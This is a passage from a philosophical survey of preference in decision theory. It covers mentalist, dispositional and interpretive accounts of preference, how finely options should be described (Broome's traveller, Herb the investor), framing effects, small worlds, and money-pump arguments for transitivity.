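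### When the judgement is missing or mistaken

Suppose one boat has every feature a buyer likes and another has every feature she dislikes. If she has never compared them overall, judgementalism implies that she has no preference and may choose either. If she has mistakenly concluded that the second boat is better, it implies that she should buy the second boat. Thoma thinks both results are wrong. An overall judgement is an attempt to add up the buyer's reasons and does not supply a new one, so a mistake in that judgement does not change which boat her reasons support.

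Thoma considers two replies. A judgementalist could restrict the theory to people whose overall judgements correctly reflect their reasons, but the theory would then offer this buyer no advice. Or they could say that the theory concerns a narrower "ought", namely doing well by the judgements one has actually made. Thoma finds it hard to see in what sense the buyer ought to buy a boat that, all things considered, she rationally ought not to buy.

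The second reply seems stronger than she allows. A buyer who is convinced that the bad boat is better, but buys the good one, acts against her own judgement, and there is reason for a theory of consistency to record that. The example is also unusually easy. If one boat is beautiful and the other cheap, the buyer may not have settled how much beauty matters to her until she makes the overall judgement. In that case she does more than add up reasons she had already weighed. Thoma accepts that little is known about how attitudes to features combine.

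She proposes that the buyer's preference is the ranking that ideal deliberation from the buyer's own reasons would support, whether or not the buyer has deliberated. The buyer then prefers the good boat in both versions of the story. This still satisfies internalism, because her preference depends only on attitudes she already has. On this view, the buyer can be wrong about her own preferences. Preferential gaps also become rarer, because failing to think about two options no longer creates one. She has a gap only if her reasons don't settle which option to favour.

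### States known by what they do

Dietrich and List, who compared preferences to electrons, defend mentalism by appealing to how scientists decide what is real. Almost every economic theory of individual choice contains a ranking or a utility function that plays the role of motivating the agent. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories cannot do without are real. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept that preferences are real too. Playing the role of motivating someone is also a sign of a mental state, so economists should provisionally treat preferences as mental. The argument needs only the claim that this role is a sign of a mental state, which is weaker than the full functionalist claim that playing the role is enough to be one.

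This position is compatible with using choices as the only evidence, but Dietrich and List deny that two theories must be the same if they predict the same choices. The polite guest who leaves the last apple may have a complicated ranking of combinations of apples and bowls, or he may simply like apples and follow a rule of manners. Both theories fit what he does, but they suggest different answers if someone asks him why, and perhaps different choices on some future occasion.

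Moscati objects that this makes every construct in a successful theory real "by fiat". The argument also assumes that there is one best theory and that it includes preferences. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer model people as following simple rules of thumb, without ranking the options. By the same argument, those rules would be real instead of preferences. Dietrich and List make an exception where there are independent reasons to doubt a theory, and a serious rival seems to be such a reason. Whether people have preferences then depends on which kind of theory turns out better, which is not yet settled.

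Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, agrees that preferences are real and explain behaviour, but denies that they have to be mental. He takes them to be dispositions that depend on belief. Calling a vase fragile means that it will break if someone drops it, which is useful to know even without knowing what happens inside the vase. Similarly, saying that an agent prefers one option means that she will choose it given certain beliefs and circumstances. Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. In Guala's example, a man who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza has the same preference each time he refuses it, first out of disgust, then because he remembers the illness and thinks it over, and later from habit.

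The mechanism need not be psychological. Suppose a buyer compares cars X, Y and Z two at a time on three criteria and, to save effort, chooses whichever car in each pair is better on at least two.

| Count | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comfort** | X | Y | Z |
| **Speed** | Z | X | Y |
| **Price** | Y | Z | X |

The buyer chooses in a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A three-member hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs arrives at the same cycle if its members' rankings of the candidates match the cars' rankings on the three counts. A psychologist can explain the buyer's preferences by her wish to save effort. The committee's cycle comes from its voting rule, and helping the members to think more clearly would not remove it. Guala recommends "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

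A functionalist can reply that a committee has mental states in the functionalist sense. Guala thinks this would matter to scientists only if a single science of the mental explained the preferences of people, committees and crabs, and he doubts that one will. He accepts that the dispute is partly about words and that dispositions leave some questions unanswered. "She chose it because she was disposed to choose it" is open to the same objection as the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala replies that economists use the disposition to explain and predict behaviour across many situations, and leave it to another science to explain the disposition.

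### Beliefs and preferences attributed together

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis turned Ramsey's method of inferring what people believe and want from what they do into an account of what beliefs and preferences are. The interpreter has to attribute both at once. If the hiker packs a waterproof coat, she may think it will keep her dry and want to be dry, or she may think it will soak her and want to be soaked. Either pair makes it rational to pack the coat. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter favours attributions that make her largely reasonable and largely right about obvious things. The interpreter then checks them against the rest of what she does and says, such as running for shelter when it rains.

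Lewis wrote in 1974 that decision theory is "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", set out systematically (quoted by Thoma). On this view, part of having beliefs and preferences is roughly fitting the theory. If no attribution of beliefs and preferences could make sense of someone's conduct, she would have no preferences at all, rather than strange ones. Davidson thought there was nothing more to having an attitude than what a fully informed interpreter could find. Lewis believed that preferences were inner states, but that common-sense principles about belief and desire determine which states they are.

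The interpretive view draws on more evidence than revealed preference theory, since speech counts as well as choice, and it does not require anyone to find a preference in the brain. Its main difficulty is that two attributions of preferences may make equally good sense of a person, and on Davidson's version there is then no fact about which is right. A charitable interpreter may also miss real confusion by attributing a tidy ranking to someone who has none.

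### Does the ranking explain the choice?

Thoma challenges the idea that decision theory is a refined version of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. In her example, a coffee drinker's choices come out consistent only if she ranks fully described outcomes, such as coffee on a day without a meeting. Thoma argues that even if this ranking were a state of the drinker's mind, it would explain very little.

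She imagines a child swapping picture cards with a friend. When an adult asks why the child picked a certain card, the child says, "Because I preferred it." The adult would suspect a joke, because he wants to know whether the card completes a set, wins games or is just prettier. Listing every feature of the outcome the child preferred would not help, because the list does not show which features attracted the child and which she put up with. A good explanation cites the child's attitude to particular features, and the same attitudes can explain many of her other choices.

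Decision theory can still help someone find those attitudes. An observer who compares the days when the woman chooses coffee with the days when she chooses tea will notice the meetings and infer that she wants to stay calm. Thoma points out that the observer can make this inference from her choices alone. Her choices are as good a guide to her attitudes as a mental ranking she acts on, and a ranking she acts against does not explain what she did.

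Decision theory also applies to fewer choices on the mental reading. When the woman makes coffee half asleep, thinking only of the taste, she has never formed an attitude to drinking coffee on a day when she has no meeting, is not running late and will leave enough for her flatmate. Yet she acts intentionally, for a reason, and sensibly. If preferences are attitudes to such detailed outcomes, decision theory does not apply to her, but on a behavioural reading it does. Her choices may be consistent because of learned habits. For example, worry about a meeting may make her stop and think before she reaches for the coffee. One could call this unconscious weighing, but Thoma sees no reason to think the weighing first produces an attitude, since it could produce the choice directly.

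Moscati agrees that ignoring the psychology behind choice has benefits, but objects that Thoma does not take the drawbacks into account. Thoma has allowed that examining this psychology may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the theory. Hausman's treatment of completeness suggests another answer. He already accepts that the objects of preference are whole states of the world and that nobody ranks them all, so the sleepy coffee drinker is one more case that the idealisation fits imperfectly.

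A mentalist can also point out that weighing does not always end in a choice. A hiker may want sun on Saturday, remember that the local farmers need rain, and come to prefer rain on balance. She cannot choose the weather, so her weighing ends in an attitude. The same can presumably happen with walks. This shows that people sometimes have total preferences as states of mind, but not that the coffee drinker has one, and Thoma seems to be right about her.

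Thoma's two arguments support different uses of the word "preference". In a theory of rational choice, she takes preference to be the ranking that a person's reasons support, and in explaining behaviour, she takes it to be a pattern of choice. Neither use requires the person to have reached a verdict.

### Four cases

The accounts differ on who has a preference, and for what, in four cases. In the first, a smoker judges that quitting would be better, all things considered, but lights a cigarette. In the second, a woman wishes that a climber who disappeared a century ago had reached the summit. In the third, a company chooses between two sites for a factory. In the fourth, a route-planning program makes perfectly consistent choices.

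| Account | Smoker prefers | The lost climber | Company | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total comparative evaluation** | smoking or quitting, depending on what "evaluation" means | preference | preference, if a ranking that guides choice is enough | same as the company |
| **Judgementalism** | quitting | preference | preference, if its board's decisions count as judgements | none, unless it makes judgements |
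| **What the agent's reasons support** | quitting, if her judgement reflects her reasons | preference | preference, if the company has reasons of its own | same as the company |
| **Functional state** | whichever state does more of the motivating | preference, if the state has other typical effects | preference | depends on how it works inside |
| **Disposition** | smoking, if she responds to its cost | doubtful | preference | preference |
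| **Interpretation** | whichever fits her conduct as a whole | preference, on the evidence of what she says | preference, if its conduct makes sense | disputed |
| **Pattern of choice** | smoking | none, or only through an imagined choice | preference, if its choices are consistent | preference |

Angner's position adds no row, because without a definition an economist can ask only whether the theory is useful in each case.

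The smoker's case is simplest for judgementalism, which implies that she prefers to quit and chooses irrationally. Hausman's account is ambiguous. If her total ranking includes everything that motivates her apart from beliefs and constraints, it includes the craving, and she prefers to smoke. If the ranking is her judgement about what is better, she prefers to quit, and she is an exception to the rule that people choose what they prefer. Guala holds that the theory of choice does not cover a cocaine habit that would continue whatever it cost, but he adds that few habits are like that, even among addicts. If the smoker cuts down when the price doubles, she has the kind of disposition he calls a preference.

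An interpreter would also want to know what she does when she is not smoking. If she buys nicotine patches and avoids the shop that sells her brand, her conduct makes most sense if she prefers to quit and sometimes lapses. If she does nothing of the sort, her judgement begins to look insincere. This seems the most reasonable way to decide the case, although functionalists may find the role of preference divided between her craving, which makes her light the cigarette, and her judgement, which makes her buy the patches.

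The case of the lost climber is hardest for accounts of preference that mention choice. Nobody can choose what happened in the past, so nobody could ever act on a disposition to choose the climber's success. Guala could add dispositions to feel glad or sorry, but that would bring him close to functionalism. The case is slightly difficult even for Bradley. His formal theory lets people rank any proposition, including one about the past, but he also describes preference as a judgement of what is desirable as an object of choice.

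A company's preference need not belong to any of its members. Guala gives the example of a family that spends half of each holiday in the mountains and half by the sea. The husband prefers the mountains and the wife prefers the sea, so neither of them holds the family's preference for an even split. A company can reach a similar compromise between two sites. Functionalists can call the resulting preference a mental state of the company, while Guala would call it a preference that is not mental. If there were a third site and the board's votes on each pair formed a cycle, Guala would still attribute preferences to the company, though intransitive ones, whereas a revealed preference theorist would find no ranking that fits the votes.

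Anyone who takes preference to be a pattern of choice would say that the program has preferences, because its choices are consistent. A functionalist would ask how the program works. It might calculate each route from a stored map and goal, or it might look up each answer in a list that a programmer prepared. The two versions could give identical answers until someone closed a bridge and updated the map. The first would then find another route, because one part of it represents the roads and another part sets the goal. The second has no separate parts to play the roles of belief and preference. Davidson would probably have denied that either version had preferences, since he held that only creatures with language have beliefs.

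## How finely options must be described

Transitivity requires that if the hiker ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. This condition applies only if B is the same option in both comparisons. Property α likewise depends on recognising the same option on two menus. Testing her preferences against either condition therefore requires first deciding when two options count as the same, and no account of what a preference is settles that question.

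Suppose a woman can bet on how far prices will rise over the next ten years, for a prize of $500,000 at the end. She thinks a 60 per cent rise is more likely than a 10 per cent rise, but she would rather bet on 10 per cent because the prize would then buy more. She seems to prefer a smaller chance of the same prize. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's remedy was to divide the prize into two outcomes, $500,000 after high inflation and $500,000 after low inflation. This is hard to object to, since she wants the money for what it will buy. It is harder to decide whether to separate two outcomes that differ only in what the agent turned down to get them.

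### Broome's traveller

The philosopher John Broome discussed such a case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A traveller called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Going to Rome instead of the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice does not come into that choice. Writing H, R and M for the three options, his preferences are

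H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

This is a cycle, although each step has an understandable reason. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that anyone can build more examples like it by finding a consideration that matters in one pairing of the options and not in the others.

The usual remedy is to split the option of staying at home. Let Hᵣ be staying at home having refused Rome, and Hₘ staying at home having refused the mountains. Maurice's preferences become

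Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ

Splitting the option removes the cycle, because the outcomes at the top and bottom of the ranking are now different. The same method dealt with Sen's polite guest and the last apple. Some theorists also apply it to Maurice Allais's gambles, by counting regret as part of the outcome.

### Too coarse or too fine

If any difference can separate two outcomes, anyone's choices between pairs of options can be redescribed so that they satisfy transitivity. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and we divide each option according to what she refused. There are now six outcomes, such as "A, having refused B". Each of her three choices compares two of the six, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity restricts only comparisons that share an option, so her choices don't violate it. The same argument works for any number of options, so no set of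 choices between pairs could violate transitivity.

Filipović's example is an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences satisfy transitivity as easily as Maurice's did if we put "Fiat, having refused Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat, having refused Volkswagen" at the bottom.

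If a theorist refused to split options at all, Maurice and the polite guest would both count as irrational. Economists often come close to this when they let people rank only bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that this allows a person to prefer an apple to a banana but not to care what is left for anyone else, so the resulting utility function misrepresents what people value.

Broome used this dilemma against a view he called moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that preferences can be irrational only in combination. If redescription can make every combination consistent, they cannot call any preferences irrational. Broome concluded that they must either accept any pattern of preferences or admit that some single preferences are irrational.

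### Limits on splitting

Broome's principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, a theorist can distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes and add rational requirements of indifference, which forbid a preference between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Herb's preferences are irrational under both versions. Under the first, the two Fiat outcomes are one outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. Under the second, the outcomes are distinct and he must be indifferent between them, but transitivity and his other preferences require him to strictly prefer one.

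On this view, Maurice is rational if staying at home really would be cowardly, because the cowardice makes that outcome worse. Filipović alters the story to show how hard it can be to decide which differences justify a preference. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a mountaineering trip. If the silliness justifies a preference, Herb can ask why his hatred does not, and if it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should give up an option he values more.

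Broome could answer that a feeling matters if it makes the outcome worse to live through, as embarrassment does when it spoils a day at home. Herb's hatred would then count too if it lasted as long as he owned the shares, but not if it passed as soon as he had bought them. This seems a sensible way to separate the cases, but it relies on a view about what makes a person's life go better, and we cannot derive that view from consistency alone. Amos Tversky, a psychologist who studied how people depart from expected utility, argued similarly in 1975 that theorists of rational choice cannot take people's evaluation of outcomes as given and examine only whether their preferences are consistent.

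Philip Pettit looked for the limit in the agent's own desires, in an argument summarised by Mamou (2018) in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. People want or dislike prospects because of the properties those prospects have. For example, an evening at the cinema may attract John as entertainment and repel him because it would disappoint his mother. Two outcomes should therefore count as different when they differ in a property the agent cares about. Decision theory cannot identify these properties, so Pettit concluded that it depends on the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Mamou finds this last step unsupported. It does fit Thoma's point that an explanation of a choice has to mention features of the options, but it doesn't determine which features a person should care about.

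James Dreier tried to save moderate Humeanism by testing preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice can never choose between Hᵣ and M, because if the mountains are on offer, staying at home means refusing them. He can still imagine the choice, roughly by asking whether he would stay at home if there were nothing cowardly about it. Since he ranks Hᵣ above R and R above M, transitivity requires him to rank Hᵣ above M. If he does, his ranking is consistent. If he would choose the mountains even then, cowardice did not produce the cycle and he is irrational. Savage's theory also requires imaginary comparisons, because it ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could have as options.

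Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she feels homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. In her case Rome needs splitting, and she may well prefer the mountains to staying at home whatever she has refused. She fails the test that Maurice passes, yet her preferences seem equally sensible. Dreier could reply by testing every comparison that depends on the alternatives, but there are many. With three options, splitting each according to what was refused gives six outcomes and fifteen pairs, only three of which are choices anyone could face. With five options there are 190 pairs and ten possible choices.

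The number of comparisons would be a serious problem if people had to work through them before choosing. But requiring that someone's preferences cover them all is no more demanding than completeness. Filipović's objection is more fundamental. Herb may have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires, such as preferring "Fiat, having refused Renault" to Volkswagen, in which case he passes the test.

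Mamou answers that the problem arises only if one starts with a poor description. Savage wrote that a description of the world should "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", and Mamou takes this to mean that outcomes must include every detail relevant to the agent before the axioms apply. The agent cannot then add details to escape a charge of inconsistency. A separate theory should determine which descriptions are correct, because if decision theory also did this, nobody could tell whether an apparent violation of the axioms came from bad preferences or a bad description.

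Filipović replies that Herb passes this test too, because what he refused is relevant to him. He argues more generally that anyone with cyclic preferences must value some option differently in different pairings, and will usually have a reason to. If she decides for herself which differences count, she will never judge her own preferences irrational.

This overlooks people whose preferences form a cycle even though they don't care what they refused. The car buyer whose choices went round in a circle was only trying to save effort. She doesn't care whether she refused Y or Z to get car X, so she can't appeal to the finer description. Doctors seem to be in a similar position. They are less likely to prescribe ibuprofen for pain when they could also prescribe piroxicam, an inferior drug. Presumably few of them think that rejecting piroxicam makes a patient on ibuprofen worse off.

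Herb's case is less clear than Filipović suggests. If Herb wants only a high return, the alternatives on offer are irrelevant to what he wants, and his cyclic preferences are a mistake by his own standards. If he also wants to avoid buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, he wants more than a high return. This want is strange, but a moderate Humean isn't committed to condemning strange wants. So if the agent's own concerns limit how finely options can be described, transitivity is a weaker requirement but still rules out some preferences. Anyone who thinks Herb is irrational even if he does want this will need something like Broome's requirements of indifference.

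Filipović prefers to leave options unsplit and give up the claim that transitivity always applies. Transitivity might be required for investments but not for choices like Maurice's, where the reasons for choosing an option depend on what it is paired with. This keeps the condition strict wherever it holds. But someone has to decide which choices it applies to, and that seems to involve the same judgement about whether the refused alternative matters.

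### Three kinds of property

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, build the properties into the formal theory, so that a theorist can state which ones she allows. In their model, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties and ignores most of what is true of it. The model has a motivational salience function, which specifies the properties that motivate the agent in each context, and a ranking of property bundles. The agent chooses the option whose salient properties form the bundle she ranks highest.

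Their example is a shopper looking at yoghurts. Being low in fat is an option property, because it belongs to the yoghurt wherever it is sold. Being the cheapest on the shelf is a relational property, because it also depends on the other yoghurts. A context property, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands or plays music, belongs to the situation alone. For Maurice, being cowardly is a relational property of staying at home, because it depends on his other options.

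The model also separates two ways a context can affect a choice. It may change which properties the shopper cares about, perhaps because a poster has made her think about her diet. Or she may care about a relational or context property itself, as the polite guest does when he avoids the last apple. Dietrich and List suggest that the first often explains framing effects and other limits on rationality, while the second is common in people who follow social norms.

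A theorist still has to defend the choice of which properties to allow, such as why "polite" is legitimate and "offered next to Volkswagen" is not. But the restriction is now explicit, and the theorist can use the model to make predictions about new situations because the same properties appear there in new combinations.

Schwarz questions what it means for a property to move an agent. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist who said she was choosing by colour would predict the same choice. Swapping the cups would show which property mattered to her. But some properties always occur together, and then no choice could show which one mattered. Someone who treats preferences as real mental states can say that there is still an answer, while someone who treats them as patterns of choice has to say that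 the two descriptions are equally good.

### Organising attitudes without judging them

All these limits assume that the axioms are a standard people can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a different response to Guala, which is to accept that a suitable description will make anyone's preferences consistent and to use the theory to organise what the person believes and wants. An observer who assumes that Maurice is consistent will look for a difference between his two ways of staying at home and discover that he minds being a coward. The assumption is useful here even though Maurice could not have violated it.

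An observer working this way still has reasons to stop dividing options more finely. A good account of a person's attitudes has to be simple as well as accurate. If the observer has to attribute to Herb a separate desire for each pair of companies, those desires will explain nothing else he does, and it is simpler to say that he chose in a circle. Guala (2006), in *Has game theory been refuted?*, also denies that game theorists can accommodate any observed behaviour by refining what the players prefer. So the organising theory can fail by fitting people badly. But an observer using it can only report Maurice's preferences, not advise him on whether to reconsider them.

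### One prospect ranked twice

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat one prospect as two. The hiker might prefer "the path my sister recommends" to "the ridge" because she doesn't know that her sister recommends the ridge. She lacks information, but her preference isn't inconsistent. Cases are harder when people have all the information and could work out that both descriptions pick out the same prospect.

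Tversky and another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, published the best-known example in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people would be saved under each programme, while another read how many would die.

| Description | Sure programme | Risky programme | Students | Chose sure | Chose risky |
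|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| **Deaths** | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 155 | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programmes. A student could reasonably choose either, but if the groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen the sure programme under one description and the risky one under the other.

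The same pattern appears in choices about money. In a problem from Eldar Shafir and Tversky, some people receive $300 and then choose between another $100 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Others receive $500 and must either give back $100 or toss a coin to decide whether they give back $200 or nothing. Both groups are choosing between a sure total of $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. The usual explanation is that people judge results as gains or losses from where they start, and that they avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it to avoid a loss.

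Jeffrey's theory cannot represent preferences that depend on how an outcome is worded. One can treat the propositions it ranks as sets of possible worlds, and "200 of the 600 live" is true in exactly the same worlds as "400 of the 600 die", so both have the same place in the ranking. A theorist could count differently worded outcomes as different outcomes, but hardly any students would say on reflection that the wording mattered to them, so changing their preference with the wording is a mistake by their own standards.

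One defence is that readers did not take the descriptions to be quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. But Dietrich and List say that Tversky and Kahneman were careful to keep the information the same. The defence is less plausible for the money problem, which states every amount.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the person knows that the descriptions are of the same option. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon may still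 be rational, because each description brings out something that matters about the act and no neutral description brings out everything that matters.

The students would probably withdraw one of their answers if they saw the two versions together, but Agamemnon already considers both descriptions of his act together and is still torn. However, his attitudes look like partial preferences, one based on duty and the other on love for his daughter. A total preference would rank the act once. If he cannot reach one, it seems more accurate to say that he has a preferential gap than that he ranks the act both above and below the alternative. Bermúdez's example still shows that considering an act under several descriptions can be a sensible part of reaching a total preference, since a person who used only one description might miss something she cares about.

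### Small worlds and unforeseen outcomes

Savage knew that nobody could follow his instruction to describe every relevant aspect. He contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. Following the first proverb to its limit would mean planning your whole life in one decision. In practice people use what Savage called small worlds, simplified descriptions that leave out many differences. The hiker's table, with two kinds of weather and three outcomes, is a small world.

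An outcome in a small world is, on closer inspection, an uncertain prospect. "Soaking" may mean being wet but warm by evening, or being chilled and ill for a week. Suppose the hiker gives these utilities of 4 and −6, and can reach the ridge by two routes. On the long route, a storm would make the two results equally likely. On the other, she would pass a hut, which raises the chance of being warm by evening to nine in ten. Her simple table has the same entries for both routes, a view in fair weather and a soaking in a storm, so it implies that she should be indifferent. But a soaking has an expected utility of −1 on the long route and 3 on the route past the hut. A small world is safe to use only if each outcome in it is worth the same whichever option and state produce it. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice a matter of judgement and experience.

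Jeffrey's theory removes the need to find outcomes that no longer contain any uncertainty. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the different ways a proposition p could be true, its desirability is

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ | p) + … + Des(pₙ) · P(pₙ | p)

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. The same rule applies again to each of the ways, so the hiker can stop at any level of detail as long as her values at that level are the right averages of those below. She can rank a soaking without listing everything that might follow from it.

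This still requires some opinion about what might follow. If the hiker has never heard of freezing fog, she has no attitude to it at all, not even that it is improbable. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people discover a new possibility, they should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Suppose she gave fair weather a probability of 0.7 and a storm 0.3, and now gives fog 0.1. Under this rule, the others should fall to 0.63 and 0.27, still in the ratio of seven to three. The rule is plausible if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but less so if learning that the ridge gets freezing fog also suggests that its weather is generally worse than she thought.

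She may also suspect that there are outcomes she has not thought of, and want to take them into account. Karni and Vierø later modelled this by adding an outcome that stands for whatever the agent cannot yet describe and assigning it a utility. She has no list of the possibilities, so she cannot average over them to get that utility, but she might base it on experience. If most surprises on past walks were unpleasant, she might set it low.

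If the hiker avoids an unfamiliar path for this reason, Guala can attribute a preference to her because she is disposed to choose the path she knows. Bradley can do so if the hiker has judged that the unknown is likely to be worse. Thoma's account of rational preference has more difficulty, because it bases the ranking on the agent's attitudes to features of the options, and the hiker cannot say which features worry her.

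## Transitivity and the argument from sure loss

Once a theorist has decided how finely to describe the options, she can check whether someone's preferences are transitive. Transitivity can fail in two main ways. Strict preferences may form a cycle, like the hiker's over the ridge, the valley and staying at home. Or indifference may not carry over from one pair to the next, as with her short, middling and long paths. The best-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, applies directly only to cycles. It is meant to show that a trader could get someone with cyclic preferences to pay for something she could have kept for free.

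### Three contracts and a fee

Ramsey had the basic idea of the argument from sure loss in the 1920s, and Davidson and two colleagues worked it out in more detail in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a job applicant and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The applicant prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She has already been offered A, and the dean lets her exchange contracts for $20 per exchange.

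| She holds | The dean offers | Why she accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | much better pay | $20 |
| C | B | more prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| B | A | more prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges. Even if the first two exchanges were free, she would lose money by paying for the third, which only returns her to A.

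The argument assumes that she trades whenever she prefers what she would get, and that her preferences stay the same throughout. It also assumes that for every strict preference, some fee is small enough to be worth paying. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the dean can keep collecting only if such a fee exists however much she has already paid.

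Finally, the argument assumes that the applicant considers each offer as if it were the last, which is its weakest assumption. If the dean knows what is coming and she doesn't, her loss may only show that he is better informed. The loss counts against her preferences only if she knows the whole series in advance, and then she can avoid it. Suppose that only the third exchange costs money, and write A⁻ for contract A less the fee. She can foresee that she would exchange B for A⁻ at the third offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers C to that, so she would refuse it. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with C, which she prefers to A, so she makes that one free exchange and refuses the next.

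### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Backward induction is reasoning from the last choice back to the first. It is one of several ways to handle a series of choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them using Homer's story of Ulysses. Ulysses has to sail past the sirens, whose song will make him want to stay on their island for ever. If he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, he has no further choice to make.

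| First choice | Second choice | Result | His ranking beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| sail free | sail on | home, with no humiliation | best |
| order the crew to tie him | none | home, with some humiliation | middle |
| sail free | stay | life on the island | worst |

A naive chooser picks the best plan in the table and takes its first step, without asking whether he will carry out the rest. A naive Ulysses sails free and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and rules out plans he would abandon. Ulysses knows that if he sailed free he would stay on the island, so he has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it even when he would otherwise have chosen differently. Defenders of resolute choice do not usually recommend it to Ulysses, because the song will change what he wants. They recommend it to people like the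 applicant, whose preferences stay the same.

Naive choice does not protect her. Gustafsson distinguishes it from myopic choice, in which she considers only the present offer, as she did in the original story. A naive applicant looks at every contract she could end up with, but none is best, because for each one there is another she prefers. She might use a more lenient rule, excluding a contract only if another one beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rules out A⁻, which is worse than A in every way that matters, but allows A, B and C. She may therefore set out to get B and make the first two exchanges. By then A is no longer available for free, and she pays to exchange B for A⁻.

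### A pump that works on people who look ahead

Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that looking ahead does not always prevent a money pump. In his version the dean repeats any offer she refuses, up to three offers in all. If she accepts the first two, she will end up with A⁻. If she accepts the first and refuses the second, the dean will offer B again and she will take it. She prefers A⁻ to B, so after accepting the first offer she would accept the other two. If she refuses the first offer, similar reasoning shows that she will end up with B, so she accepts all three offers and pays.

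This reasoning includes predictions about what the applicant would do after an irrational choice. If refusing the first offer is irrational, an applicant who has refused it has reason to doubt that she will choose sensibly later, and the predictions become unreliable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem with a different series of offers in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The applicant again starts with A and knows which offers are coming.

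| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | keeps A but pays the fee, and the offers end | goes on to the second offer |
| Second | gets B, and the offers end | goes on to the third offer |
| Third | gets C | keeps A and pays nothing |

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, and she takes A⁻. She pays to keep A, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

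Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. She would then still be rational at the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, she would expect to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so she would have to accept the second offer and take B. Since she prefers A⁻ to B, it was then irrational to refuse the first offer, which contradicts the supposition.

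The fee can also be large. If she would still prefer each contract to the next when it cost a cent more, however much both cost, the dean can add earlier offers, each priced a cent higher than the one after it. With enough offers, reasoning by backward induction will lead her to pay over a million dollars at the first.

Gustafsson lists what the argument still has to assume, apart from this kind of foresight and the existence of a suitable fee:

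- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, and not on options that are already gone.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

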